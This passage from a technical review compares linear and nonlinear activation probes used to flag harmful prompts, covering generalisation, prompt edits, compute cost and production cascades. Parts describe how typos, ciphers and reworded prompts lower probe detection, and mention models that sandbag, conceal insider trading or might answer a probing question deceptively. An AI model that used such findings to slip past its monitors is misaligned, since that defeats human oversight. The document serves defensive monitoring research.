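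The probes' average kappa was 0.587 on held-out essays from collections used in training, but 0.379 on essays from a collection left out of training. A baseline that used only the lengths of essays, sentences and words fell from 0.446 to 0.336. The probes' lead over this baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, much as the lead of Tsatsos's probes over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench.

The MLP classifier can be compared with logistic regression, since both predict a separate probability for each grade. At each probe's best layer, the MLP did better on six of the seven embedding models for familiar collections, but on only three for new ones. When results were averaged over all the layers tried, the MLP was ahead on six of the seven even for new collections, by 0.014 to 0.034. Similarly, on WildGuardMix, the TPC helped more at layers where the linear probe did poorly. Part of the benefit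 of a flexible probe may be that choosing the wrong layer hurts its performance less.

Extra capacity seems to make little difference when a probe is tested on a new dataset, and it sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. It looks most useful when developers tune the probe carefully, have tens of thousands of labelled prompts and are unsure which layer is best. ToxicChat, which contains short queries from real users, is the only harm dataset on which a nonlinear probe has shown a large advantage, and much of that advantage could come from where the threshold was set. With a few hundred examples or untuned settings, a linear probe is the safer choice. Developers would probably gain more from adding training prompts that resemble their real traffic and setting the threshold on harmless examples from that traffic than from adding hidden layers or squared terms.

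## Controlled edits to prompts: what the probes respond to

When a probe does badly on a new dataset, the wording, length, topics and labelling rule have usually all changed at once. A controlled edit changes one property of a prompt and keeps the rest. Replacing "bomb" with "bread" in "How to make a bomb" removes the harm but keeps the sentence pattern, so a probe that detects harm should stop flagging the prompt. A typo changes the spelling but not the meaning, so the score should barely change.

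Probes need such checks even when their AUROC is nearly perfect. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a probe on an agent that operates a computer from screenshots. The probe separated clean inputs from attacked ones almost perfectly. The researchers then tried a baseline that used a single number computed from the text, and visual controls that matched the attack in irrelevant respects. They concluded that the AUROC did not by itself show that the probe detects malicious content, although the probe may partly do so.

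### Harmless prompts in a harmful pattern

*False Sense of Security* combines a test on new data with several kinds of prompt edits. Its main probe is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that chooses the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. The probe takes as input the last token's activation at the last layer.

For the test on new data, the researchers trained 14 probes, two for each of seven language models. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench prompts and between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench prompts. On Dolly, a set of harmless prompts, they correctly classified 79.2% to 95.2% of the prompts.

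Nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones, so an overly strict threshold can't be the only reason they missed harmful prompts. They must also have scored many harmless prompts above harmful ones. One possible reason is that the harmful training prompts were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions. A probe that had learned to flag questions would miss the harmful instructions in AdvBench and flag the harmless questions in Dolly.

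The choice of layer made little difference. Probes at the first, middle and last layers of three models detected 23% to 46% of AdvBench prompts. Even the first-layer probes were 94% to 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training sources. The model has combined little information across the prompt by the first layer, so a shallow cue was apparently enough to tell the sources apart.

A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, was also 84% to 100% accurate on held-out prompts, and mostly above 95%, so these datasets are easy to separate by vocabulary. This doesn't prove the probes use vocabulary, because two classifiers can reach the same score with different cues. The researchers didn't run naive Bayes on the new datasets, where a difference between it and the probes would have been more informative.

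The rewritten prompts test the cues more directly. GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones and kept the grammar and length, as in the bread example. The probes had trained on the original harmful prompts and on harmless ones from Alpaca or Dolly. Since the cleaned prompts are harmless, the correct result is to pass them, but the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them. (The paper's caption describes these results as high accuracy on cleaned prompts, which contradicts its own figures.)

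GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless meaning. The table shows the percentage of prompts that probes trained with Alpaca wrongly flagged.

| Language model | Source of prompts | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0 | 2.0 |
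| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5 | 0.0 |

The researchers conclude that the probes learned instructional patterns, the typical phrasing of the harmful prompts. They identify trigger words as a second cue because the probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words.

The first half of this experiment is convincing evidence that the probe responds to something other than harm, because it flags three quarters of these harmless prompts. The size of the effect is less certain. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of prompts only if the test included rewrites of all 200 HarmBench prompts, and the probe had probably trained on most of the originals with the label "harmful". A rewrite that differs by one or two words may produce activations close to the original's, which could increase the share of rewrites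 flagged.

The paraphrasing result is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't paraphrase the original harmful prompts. These probes also classified most harmful prompts from unfamiliar datasets as harmless, so they may do the same with almost any text unlike their harmful training examples. If they also miss paraphrased requests for a bomb, the drop in the last column doesn't show that they detect harm more accurately.

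When asked whether prompts were harmful, three of the language models themselves answered correctly for 96.5% to 99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench. However, the question may cause a model to compute something that is missing from its activations for the prompt alone.

Only one part of the paper compares probe types. On Gemma 3 4B, an SVM, logistic regression and an MLP with 100 hidden units were all 99.0% accurate on data like their training data. All three wrongly flagged about 70% to 77% of the cleaned prompts. After paraphrasing, the MLP flagged 9.8% and the SVM 17.3%. This test includes no harmful prompts, so the MLP may be less likely to flag any prompt, harmful or not.

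### When removing words reverses the ranking

*The Illusion of Intent* removes from prompts the words that best predict the label. This edit lowered the AUROC of linear probes from 1.0 to below 0.10 for several language models. The researchers take this as evidence that the probes are sophisticated keyword counters.

If a probe only counted keywords, it would give every prompt about the same score once the keywords were removed, and its AUROC would be near 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probe still separates the two classes well but usually scores harmless prompts higher than harmful ones. Reversing the sign of its scores would raise the AUROC above 0.90.

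The edit itself could make harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones. Suppose harmful prompts score 3 on average and harmless ones −2, and alarming words contribute 6 points to the harmful score. Deleting those words lowers the harmful average to −3. This reversal requires the remaining text of harmful prompts to score lower than ordinary harmless prompts. Deletion can make that more likely by leaving short, broken sentences in the harmful prompts while the harmless ones stay intact. Deleting words that are typical of harmless prompts could also raise the harmless scores.

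Two further tests would help distinguish these explanations. Deleting the same number of random words from both classes would show how much of the shift comes from broken text. Training a new probe on the edited prompts would show whether their activations still contain usable information about harm. The collapse shows that the original probe depended heavily on the deleted words, but other things may also have affected its score.

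To avoid broken text, the paper's second test uses harmful and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary but different intent. Standard probes also had trouble with these prompts. In a small pilot, training on contrasting pairs made the probes considerably more robust without making them more complex.

### Ordinary typos

*Latent Undertow*, introduced in the previous section for its test on 29 datasets, is mainly about typos. The researchers replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard and measured the angle between a token's activations before and after the edit. On average, the activation turned by 43° to 56° in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a small Gemma 4 model, while its length barely changed. For comparison, the last-token activations of two different prompts in Llama are 34.6° apart on average. About ten tokens after the typo, the effect was below 15% of its initial size.

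A probe that reads only the last token's activation is most vulnerable to edits near the end of the prompt. Changing "What is the capital of France?" to "What is the capital of Crance?" rotated that activation by 44°, although Llama identified the typo and answered "Paris".

The researchers made an average of 3.3 character edits per prompt, mostly near the end. The last-token linear probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the share of malicious prompts it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Resetting the threshold did not recover the loss. In a second test, the researchers put typos in every other word. The table shows the loss in detection at a 1% false-positive rate, in percentage points.

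| Probe | Tokens used | Edits near the end | Every second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| MLP | Last | 12.5 | not reported |
| Linear | Mean of last 16 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| MLP | Mean of all | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention | All, weighted | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax | All, maximum | 0.5 | 3.9 |

The first two rows give the clearest comparison of probe shapes in this group of studies, because both probes read the same token from the same model layer. Adding a hidden layer to the probe did not protect it against the edits. Using more tokens nearly eliminated the loss from edits near the end of the prompt, even for a linear probe.

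Averaging over all tokens was the worst pooling rule when typos were spread throughout the prompt. The MLP, attention and MultiMax probes all have hidden layers of 100 units, so the difference between them probably comes from pooling. Averaging gives damaged tokens as much weight as the rest, whereas attention and MultiMax can favour tokens that still carry a clear signal.

Part of the loss in the last column may occur because typos this frequent change how the language model understands the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the replies and found that the model had understood the same intent in 94.6% of all the pairs it checked. But with typos in every second word, only 50% to 76% of replies were equivalent to the originals, depending on the model and type of prompt. The model also answered some malicious prompts that it had refused without the typos.

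The researchers also tried two remedies that keep the last-token linear probe. Adding random typos to the training prompts raised detection on the edited prompts from 85.4% to 93.8%. The other remedy appends a fixed 30-token text after the user's message, takes the activation at the end of that text, and discards the text before the model replies. This puts the probe's input further from the typos. A probe retrained at this position caught 98.7% of the edited malicious prompts.

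The added text also raised the linear probe's accuracy on unseen datasets from 77.5% to 81.5%. Without the added text, the attention probe had reached 81.0% and MultiMax 82.1%. Most of the linear probe's disadvantage in that comparison therefore came from where it took its input.

### What trigger words cannot explain

Some probes work on text that a word-based classifier cannot recognise. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested language models fine-tuned to use ciphers, which replace the letters of a message according to a rule. Probes trained on the original models reached an AUROC of up to 98.85% on the enciphered attacks. The enciphered text doesn't contain the usual trigger words, so the probes cannot depend on spelling alone.

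The probes may still depend on individual words. A model that understands the cipher has to decode "bomb" internally, and the probe could respond to the decoded word rather than to the request as a whole. The same paper warns that probes that score text as it arrives often flag harmless biology prompts because of their technical vocabulary. Enciphering such a harmless prompt would be a useful further test.

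Tsatsos's probes outperformed his text classifier on XSTest. Because the safe and unsafe prompts there share alarming words, this is better evidence for probes than a cipher alone. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) measures how far an activation's direction deviates from that of ordinary prompts. It reports an even stronger result, an AUROC of 1.000 between harmful prompts and XSTest's harmless ones in all six models. Differences in phrasing between the two sets can also produce perfect separation, so the result would be more convincing on pairs of prompts that differ only in intent.

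Llorente-Saguer's linear probes, which could not use final punctuation as a cue, also worked on three harm benchmarks outside their training data. This result and the pilot on contrasting pairs suggest that linear probes can avoid the failures reported in *False Sense of Security*.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), which shares two authors with the typo study, compared several versions of the added text on datasets that the probe had not trained on. One version was an instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign. Another had the same format but used the labels A and B without defining them. On Llama 3.1 8B, the first raised AUROC by 3.8 points and the second by 3.6, whereas an off-topic sentence lowered it by 0.1. The two instructions also produced similar gains on Gemma 4 12B (3.2 and 2.7 points). Gains on Qwen3.5 9B were small.

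David and Fomin argue that trigger words cannot explain the gain, since "A" and "B" contain no attack vocabulary. The added text has no such vocabulary, but the user's message still contains all its original words, and the instruction could make them easier for the probe to use. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects actual harmfulness.

Their results are more informative about probe choice. The added text also improved MLP, attention and MultiMax probes, by an average of 0.4 to 4.5 points depending on the model and probe. A developer can therefore get some of the improvement by changing the activations the probe receives, whatever the probe's architecture.

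### Choosing which directions to use

A probe can fail on new data even when the activations it reads contain the right information in linear form. Yoo and Skapars (2026) show this for deceptive answers, not for harmful prompts, in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained logistic regression on Llama 3.1 8B's answers in role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. In one, the model plays a trader who may conceal insider trading in a report, and in another it deliberately underperforms (sandbagging).

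They first expressed each activation in terms of principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. They kept the first 100 and searched for a smaller set that transferred well. Each step added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset, but they trained the probe's weights only on the role-playing data. The search selected 8 to 15 components.

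| AUROC | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, selected components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

All three probes are linear, so the poor results in the first row come from the original training data, which led the probe to the wrong direction, and not from the shape of the boundary. The results in the last row may be slightly too high, because a probe trained on the new dataset can also learn cues specific to that dataset. The second row is also an upper limit, since a developer facing a new kind of deception has no labelled examples to guide the search.

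The useful components were hard to identify without such examples. Choosing those with the largest weights in the role-playing probe worked no better than using the full activation, and choosing those with the most variation did poorly on both datasets in the table. The second result weakens one argument in *False Sense of Security*, whose plots show harmful and cleaned prompts close together along the main principal components, because information about harm may lie along components that vary less.

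Yoo and Skapars then asked GPT-5-mini to describe each component from its most extreme training examples and to rate how likely the component was to transfer. It gave higher ratings to general contrasts, such as denying something versus giving details, than to habits of wording. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated components reached 0.881 on the insider trading report but only 0.662 on sandbagging. Restricting a linear probe can therefore help it transfer, at least on one model with one training set. It is not yet known whether this also applies to nonlinear probes.

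### Training data or a more flexible probe?

Suppose every harmful prompt in a training set begins with "How to make" and no harmless one does. A probe that detects this phrase and a probe that detects harm would then both classify every training prompt correctly. The labels do not distinguish between them, and regularisation favours whichever cue the activations express most strongly. Adding squared terms or a hidden layer increases the number of rules that fit these labels, but does not help identify the right one. The training set would distinguish the two rules if it also included harmless prompts such as "How to make bread" and harmful prompts with other openings.

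Much larger classifiers have the same problem. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested language models fine-tuned to resist malicious instructions. Inserting a single word or symbol common in attacks raised their refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%. These models have far more capacity than an MLP probe, so capacity alone does not stop a classifier from relying on such cues.

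A direct test would train linear, bilinear and MLP probes with and without such counterexamples, using the same layer and pooling, and compare them on edited prompts. None of these studies ran that test. *False Sense of Security* compared probe types but did not vary the training data in that comparison. The typo study comes closer because it tested changes to both the probe and the training data. Adding a hidden layer at the last token gave no protection, while training on typos recovered 8.4 of the 12 points. But the study trained only the linear probe on typos, and typos test robustness to spelling rather than recognition of harm.

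An indirect comparison also suggests that training data affects how many harmful prompts a probe catches. On Gemma 3 27B, one of the two probes in *False Sense of Security* caught 33 of the 200 HarmBench prompts and the other caught none. On the same language model, Oldfield and colleagues' linear probe caught 198 after training on WildGuardMix, a far larger dataset that includes harmless prompts resembling harmful ones. A nonlinear boundary cannot explain any of this difference, because the better probe was linear. The training data may not explain all of it, since the probes also differed in layer and pooling.

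A developer whose probe flags harmless rewrites should therefore first add such rewrites to the training set, along with harmful requests in unfamiliar wording. A more flexible probe may then help if, in the new examples, the same phrase is harmful with some topics and harmless with others in ways that a weighted sum cannot capture. Nobody in these studies tested a bilinear probe or a TPC on edited prompts, so it is unknown whether their product terms help with such cases.

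## Cost, and why linear probes run on every request

Nearly all requests to a chatbot are harmless, so a detector that runs on every request uses nearly all its compute on text that needs no action. Developers therefore want a detector that needs little compute, and linear probes need the least. But bilinear and MLP probes also use almost no compute compared with the language model they monitor, so compute alone cannot explain why developers choose linear probes.

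### Operations per token

For each token, a language model does roughly one multiply-add (a multiplication and an addition) per parameter, so Gemma 3 27B needs about 27 billion per token. A probe also needs about one per parameter each time it computes a score. The table compares the probes that Oldfield and colleagues trained on Gemma with two language models they tested as harm detectors, Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 3. The figures are calculated as if every detector processed every token.

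| Detector | Parameters | Share of Gemma's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 5,377 | 1 part in 5 million |
| Bilinear probe, rank 64 | 344,129 | 1 part in 78,000 |
| TPC, degree 5 | 1,381,889 | 1 part in 20,000 |
| MLP probe | 1,382,147 | 1 part in 20,000 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 2.6 billion | 1 part in 10 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8.0 billion | 1 part in 3 |

The MLP probe needs 257 times as many operations as the linear probe, but Llama Guard 3 needs about 5,800 times as many as the MLP probe. A developer who rejects a second language model because it takes too much compute has no comparable reason to reject an MLP probe.

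In practice these probes use even less compute, because they average the activations first and compute one score per prompt. For a prompt of 500 tokens, the MLP adds about one part in ten million to the model's own compute. The averaging takes 5,376 additions per token, about as much work as a linear probe that scores every token.

A probe that reads every layer needs more computation, but still very little. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a linear probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B needs 377,000 operations per token, counting multiplications and additions separately. Gemma 3 4B, a small model that could serve as a separate classifier, needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe estimate assumes activations with 4,096 entries, whereas Oldfield and colleagues give 5,376. Using the larger number would raise the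 probe's operation count by 31%, which is still very little computation.

The TPC can use less compute by stopping early. After each degree, it converts the score so far into a probability of harm. It stops if that probability is below a chosen limit, such as 0.1, or above one minus the limit, and otherwise goes on to the next degree. Oldfield and colleagues found that stopping early often matched the F1 of the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt, on average, than the linear probe.

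To keep the average that low, nearly all prompts must stop at the linear term. If just 1% of them ran through all five degrees, the average compute would be 3.6 times that of the linear probe. But stopping early can save at most 0.005% of Gemma's compute, because that is all the full TPC adds.

### Measured time and memory

Operation counts leave out fixed overhead, such as the time taken to fetch the activations and start the calculation on the graphics processor (GPU). *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports timings for a linear probe that predicts whether a model needs an external tool. A linear probe for harm does the same calculation. On six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the probe took 0.35 to 0.69 milliseconds. The model itself typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to process the prompt and 5 to 50 milliseconds to generate each token of the reply.

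The largest of these probes had 11 times as many inputs as the smallest but took less than twice as long. Most of the time therefore seems to be fixed overhead, which an MLP would also have. If the prompt takes only 10 milliseconds to process, a probe that takes 0.38 milliseconds adds almost 4%, but only once per request.

Oldfield and colleagues timed the TPC against their deeper MLP with about the same number of parameters. The MLP was faster on the smallest batches of prompts. On medium and large batches, which are more realistic for a busy service, the two took about the same time, and the TPC was faster at full numerical precision.

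A separate guard model also takes up memory. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) measured peak GPU memory with Llama 3.2 3B as the chatbot. The total was 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes with any of the paper's probes attached, and 8.0 to 22.8 gigabytes with a guard model in front of the chatbot. The probe with several attention heads was noticeably slower than those with simple pooling, though still much faster than any guard model. The way a probe combines tokens can therefore affect its speed more than a hidden layer does.

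The difference between linear and MLP probes becomes clear when a developer runs very many of them. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 probes at once alongside Gemma 2 9B on a single GPU. The table shows how much memory the probes' weights took up and what share of normal throughput and cache capacity remained. The cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, so a smaller cache allows fewer or shorter simultaneous conversations.

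| Input | Probe | Weights (MiB) | Throughput | Cache capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, last token | Linear | 6.8 | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| One layer, last token | MLP | 110 | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| All 42 layers, last token | Linear | 287 | 95.2% | 99.4% |
| All 42 layers, last token | MLP | 4,594 | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| All 42 layers, mean of all tokens | Linear | 287 | 95.8% | 99.3% |
| All 42 layers, mean of all tokens | MLP | 4,594 | 81.3% | 68.5% |

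On one layer, 1,000 MLPs reduced throughput by only 1.3 percentage points more than 1,000 linear probes did, so a developer with a single harm probe would not notice the difference. With all 42 layers, the gap grew to between 10 and 15 points. (The probes on layers other than layer 20 had random weights, so these tests measure cost and not accuracy.)

Much of the larger gap comes from storage. A linear score over many layers is a sum with one part per layer, so the system can add each part as soon as its layer has run, discard the activation, and keep only one running number per probe. For 1,000 linear probes, this took 3.9 KiB per request. The MLPs used stored averages of the activations from all 42 layers, which took 588 KiB. When Spanioli and David stored the same averages for the linear probes, throughput fell from 95.8% to 85.1%, not far above the MLPs' 81.3%.

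An MLP could avoid most of this storage too. The sizes of the weights suggest that each MLP had 16 hidden units. Each unit starts by computing a weighted sum, which the system could build up layer by layer. It would then store 16 running sums per probe, or about 63 KiB for all 1,000 probes. Spanioli and David didn't test this, so their results overstate how much storage a hidden layer needs.

The extra compute that MLPs need added almost no accuracy on 24 of the classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. A three-layer MLP averaged 83.82%, and logistic regression averaged 83.76%.

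### Scoring tokens as they arrive

Linear probes are convenient to train and run because of a property that the first section noted: the order of averaging and scoring does not change the result. For a text of T tokens with activations z₁ to z_T,

w₀ + w·(z₁ + … + z_T)/T = [(w₀ + w·z₁) + … + (w₀ + w·z_T)]/T

A developer can therefore train the probe on one averaged vector per prompt and use the same weights to score individual tokens while the model writes its reply. If the average score after nine tokens is 1 and the tenth token scores 3, the new average is 1 + (3 − 1)/10 = 1.2. The system only has to store the average and the number of tokens.

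Training on each prompt's average activation also saves disk space. With activations as long as Gemma's and two bytes per entry, the averages for 70,000 prompts take up 0.75 gigabytes. Storing every token's activation would take 376 gigabytes if each prompt had 500 tokens.

An MLP does not have this property. Suppose an MLP has one hidden unit, whose weighted sum is 6 for the first token of a four-token text and −2 for each of the other three. The MLP's score is the unit's output minus 1, and it flags any score above 0.

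- If the system averages first, the unit's weighted sum is (6 − 2 − 2 − 2)/4 = 0. The ReLU function leaves 0 unchanged, the score is −1, and the text passes.
- If the system scores each token first, ReLU turns the weighted sums into 6, 0, 0 and 0. The token scores are 5, −1, −1 and −1, their average is 0.5, and the probe flags the text.

A bilinear probe has the same problem, because the average of the squares of several numbers exceeds the square of their average by their variance. For the four numbers above, the average of the squares is 12 and the square of the average is 0.

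An MLP can still monitor a reply as the model writes it. The developer can either give it the running average of the activations, the kind of input it was trained on, or train it on individual tokens from the start. The first option requires more memory per request, and the second requires more storage during training.

Linear probes also lose the property if the system does anything other than average the token scores. If the four numbers above are a linear probe's token scores, their average is 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. But if the system converts each score into a probability before averaging, the result is 0.34. The property is therefore convenient for probes that use a plain average, but many probes in use combine the token scores in other ways.

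### Labels, retraining and explanations

The tests on small datasets suggested that a linear probe is the safer choice when there are few labelled examples. Large developers rarely have too few, because they can use language models to write tens of thousands. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their linear probe on about a quarter of their conversations because adding more did not improve it. An MLP might have made better use of the rest, but they do not report trying one.

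Retraining a linear probe is also more predictable, because logistic regression, unlike MLP training, should give practically the same weights on every run. If a developer adds 1,000 prompts and the linear probe starts to raise more false alarms, the new prompts must be the cause. With an MLP, the increase might come from the random starting weights instead. Oldfield and colleagues trained each probe with five random seeds but give only the averages in their tables, so it is unclear how much this matters for harm detection.

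An MLP takes more compute to retrain than a linear probe, but the difference is small compared with the compute needed to produce the activations. Whenever a developer replaces the language model, the new model has to process all the training prompts again. For about 69,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, Gemma would need around 190 quadrillion multiply-adds. Oldfield and colleagues' search for the best MLP settings tried 27 combinations, with 50 passes through the data for each, and I estimate that it takes about 0.2% as much compute.

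A linear probe's score is also easier to explain. Each activation entry contributes its value times its weight, and the score is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. But a human reviewer learns as little from a list of 5,376 contributions as from the TPC's list of pairs.

A breakdown by token is more useful. In a linear probe with mean pooling, each token contributes its own score divided by the number of tokens, so in the four-token example the first token adds 1.5 and each of the others subtracts 0.5. A reviewer could highlight the tokens that raised the score most to see which phrase triggered the alarm. A highlighted token may not be the harmful word itself, because its activation also carries information from earlier tokens.

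Spanioli and David take explanation much further by replacing the weighted sum with a short logical rule over sparse-autoencoder features, such as "flag the text if feature A or feature B is active". One rule for detecting spam includes features for promotional insurance offers and online lending. Rules with up to five logic gates had an average accuracy of 80.5%, 3.3 points below logistic regression, even though the rules could use every layer and token while logistic regression could use only one layer and one token. Spanioli and David have not tested whether people understand these rules better than a linear probe's largest weights.

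### Anthropic's comparison with separate classifiers

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested how good a separate classifier must be to match a probe that adds almost no computation. The task was to detect prompts that seek information about biological weapons. Claude 3.5 models wrote about 70,000 training prompts, half of them harmful, and the researchers varied these with translations, ciphers and jailbreak templates. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions, disguised in familiar and new ways, and 2,500 inputs from people who had succeeded in getting harmful answers from an earlier system. The harmless test prompts included some from OR-Bench that only sound harmful.

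They compared three linear probes on the largest model of the Claude 3 Sonnet family:

- The mean probe averages the activations of all tokens.
- The moving-average probe is trained in the same way, but in use it converts each token's score into a probability. At each token, it averages the new probability with the previous moving average, and its final score is the highest value the moving average reaches. After a run of tokens near 0, one token with a probability of 1 raises the average to 0.5, a second to 0.75 and a third to 0.875.
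- The suffix probe adds a question after the prompt, asking whether the conversation contains harmful biological information, and reads the activation at the last token of the question.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned four smaller models from the same family as separate classifiers. From smallest to largest, these used about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run as the monitored model. The researchers measured performance with a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives equal weight to the ranges from 0.1% to 1% and from 1% to 10%.

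| Detector | Assumed cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | below the 0.6% classifier |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3% | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Last layer retrained | 4.25% | about equal to the 25% classifier |

Anthropic does not disclose the size of its models, so the figures of 0.1% and 4.25% are only illustrative. Based on the arithmetic for Gemma, a linear probe on one layer appears to take about 5,000 times less compute than the 0.1% figure implies.

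The mean and moving-average probes differ only in how they combine tokens, yet one does worse than the smallest classifier and the other does better than a classifier more than three times that size. Pooling alone therefore made a large difference on this test set. The study didn't include bilinear or MLP probes, so it doesn't show whether switching to one of those would have helped as much.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the separate classifiers, because the researchers trained each small model on an amount of data proportional to its size. They acknowledge that longer training could have improved these models. They also did not test any detector against attackers who adapt to it.

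### The price of a cascade

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also used the probes as the first stage of a cascade, with the largest model as the second. Their formula for the cost is

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. The formula ignores harmful prompts because they are so rare in real traffic. If the first stage costs 0.1% and passes 5% of prompts to a full-size model, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1%. The second stage accounts for nearly all of it.

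The table applies the formula to four possible first stages. The last column shows how many prompts each could pass on if the whole cascade can use at most 5% as much compute as the monitored model.

| First stage | Its own cost | Total if 5% pass on | Share it can pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| Second-smallest classifier | 2% | 7% | 3% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | 8% | 2% |
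| Last layer retrained | 4.25% | 9.25% | 0.75% |

In the experiments, cascades that started with the moving-average probe or the retrained layer cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The retrained layer generally did better, but when the compute budget was below 5%, the moving-average probe worked best as the first stage. Some cascades did slightly better than the largest model alone. The researchers think this is because the two stages make different mistakes, so the first removes many harmless prompts that the second would have flagged.

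The formula also shows that an MLP's extra operations matter little. By the arithmetic for Gemma, replacing a linear first stage with an MLP on the same layer adds compute equal to 0.005% of what the monitored model uses. The MLP offsets this if it keeps one more harmless prompt in 20,000 from reaching the full-size model. In a cascade, then, saving compute is a reason to choose whichever probe makes fewer mistakes, even if it is more complex.

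### Spending more compute inside the language model

One way to use extra compute is to retrain a layer of the model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues copied the model's last layer and trained the copy to complete a verdict on whether the conversation was harmful, leaving the original unchanged. A full transformer layer can do far more than an MLP probe because it combines information across tokens and its training starts from weights that already process language. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement. Classifiers with few retrained layers did worse than fully trained ones on data like their training data but about as well on the new test prompts, so validation scores would have been misleading about performance on those prompts.

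Another way is to add a yes-or-no question to the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and apply a linear probe to the activation at the last token, before the model answers. Tillman and Mossing (2025) call this prompted probing in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They tested it at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o, with tasks that included detecting harassment and violence.

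The prompted probe needed fewer labelled examples than the other methods to reach a given AUROC. It beat an ordinary last-token probe trained on the same data, most clearly when there were few examples. With enough examples, the ordinary probe could also beat the model's own yes-or-no answer. Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on English texts and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on conversations and tested them on other texts. Among probes that performed equally well on data like their training data, prompting either improved the results of these tests or made no difference.

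The amount of computation depends on where the prompt names the category of harm. Suppose a developer wants to check a 1,000-token conversation for ten kinds of harm, using a 40-token question for each. If the category appears both before and after the conversation, the model has to process the conversation ten times, for a total of at least 10,400 tokens. If the category appears only afterwards, the model can process the conversation once and reuse the result, for a total of 1,400 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found the second approach almost as accurate. *BoRP* (2026) describes the same saving for a system that checks each conversation against many criteria.

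Even the version that needs less compute processes more tokens than the conversation contained, because Tillman and Mossing first convert the conversation to plain text, which the model has to process again. Anthropic's suffix probe adds its question to the original prompt, so the model only has to process the question, and the assumed overhead is 3% rather than more than 100%.

Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing to developers who have the extra compute it needs. For those who don't, they recommend probes on sparse-autoencoder features, or ordinary linear probes if training an autoencoder also takes too much compute. In their experience, a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. They also warn that a model might recognise the question added in prompted probing and answer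 deceptively. An ordinary probe avoids this risk because it adds no text.

### A linear probe in production

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe Anthropic's next system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It puts a linear probe in front of a separate classifier to screen Claude Sonnet 4.5's conversations for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe scores the model's activations while it writes its reply. If the score gets too high, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the conversation.

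Training this kind of probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole conversation. A harmful conversation may start with hundreds of harmless tokens, and ordinary training would push the probe to score all of them as harmful. The researchers made two changes to deal with this.

First, they averaged the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. If one token scores 10 and the other 15 score −2, the average is −1.25, so a single outlier does not make the text look harmful. When the probe is in use, a moving average replaces the window because it requires storing only one number per conversation.

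Second, they weighted the training penalty at each position by eˢ, where s is the averaged score, and rescaled the weights to add up to 1. If a conversation has two positions, with averaged scores of −3 and 2, the second gets 99.3% of the weight.

| Label of the conversation | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.59 | 0.15 |
| Harmless | 1.09 | 2.11 |

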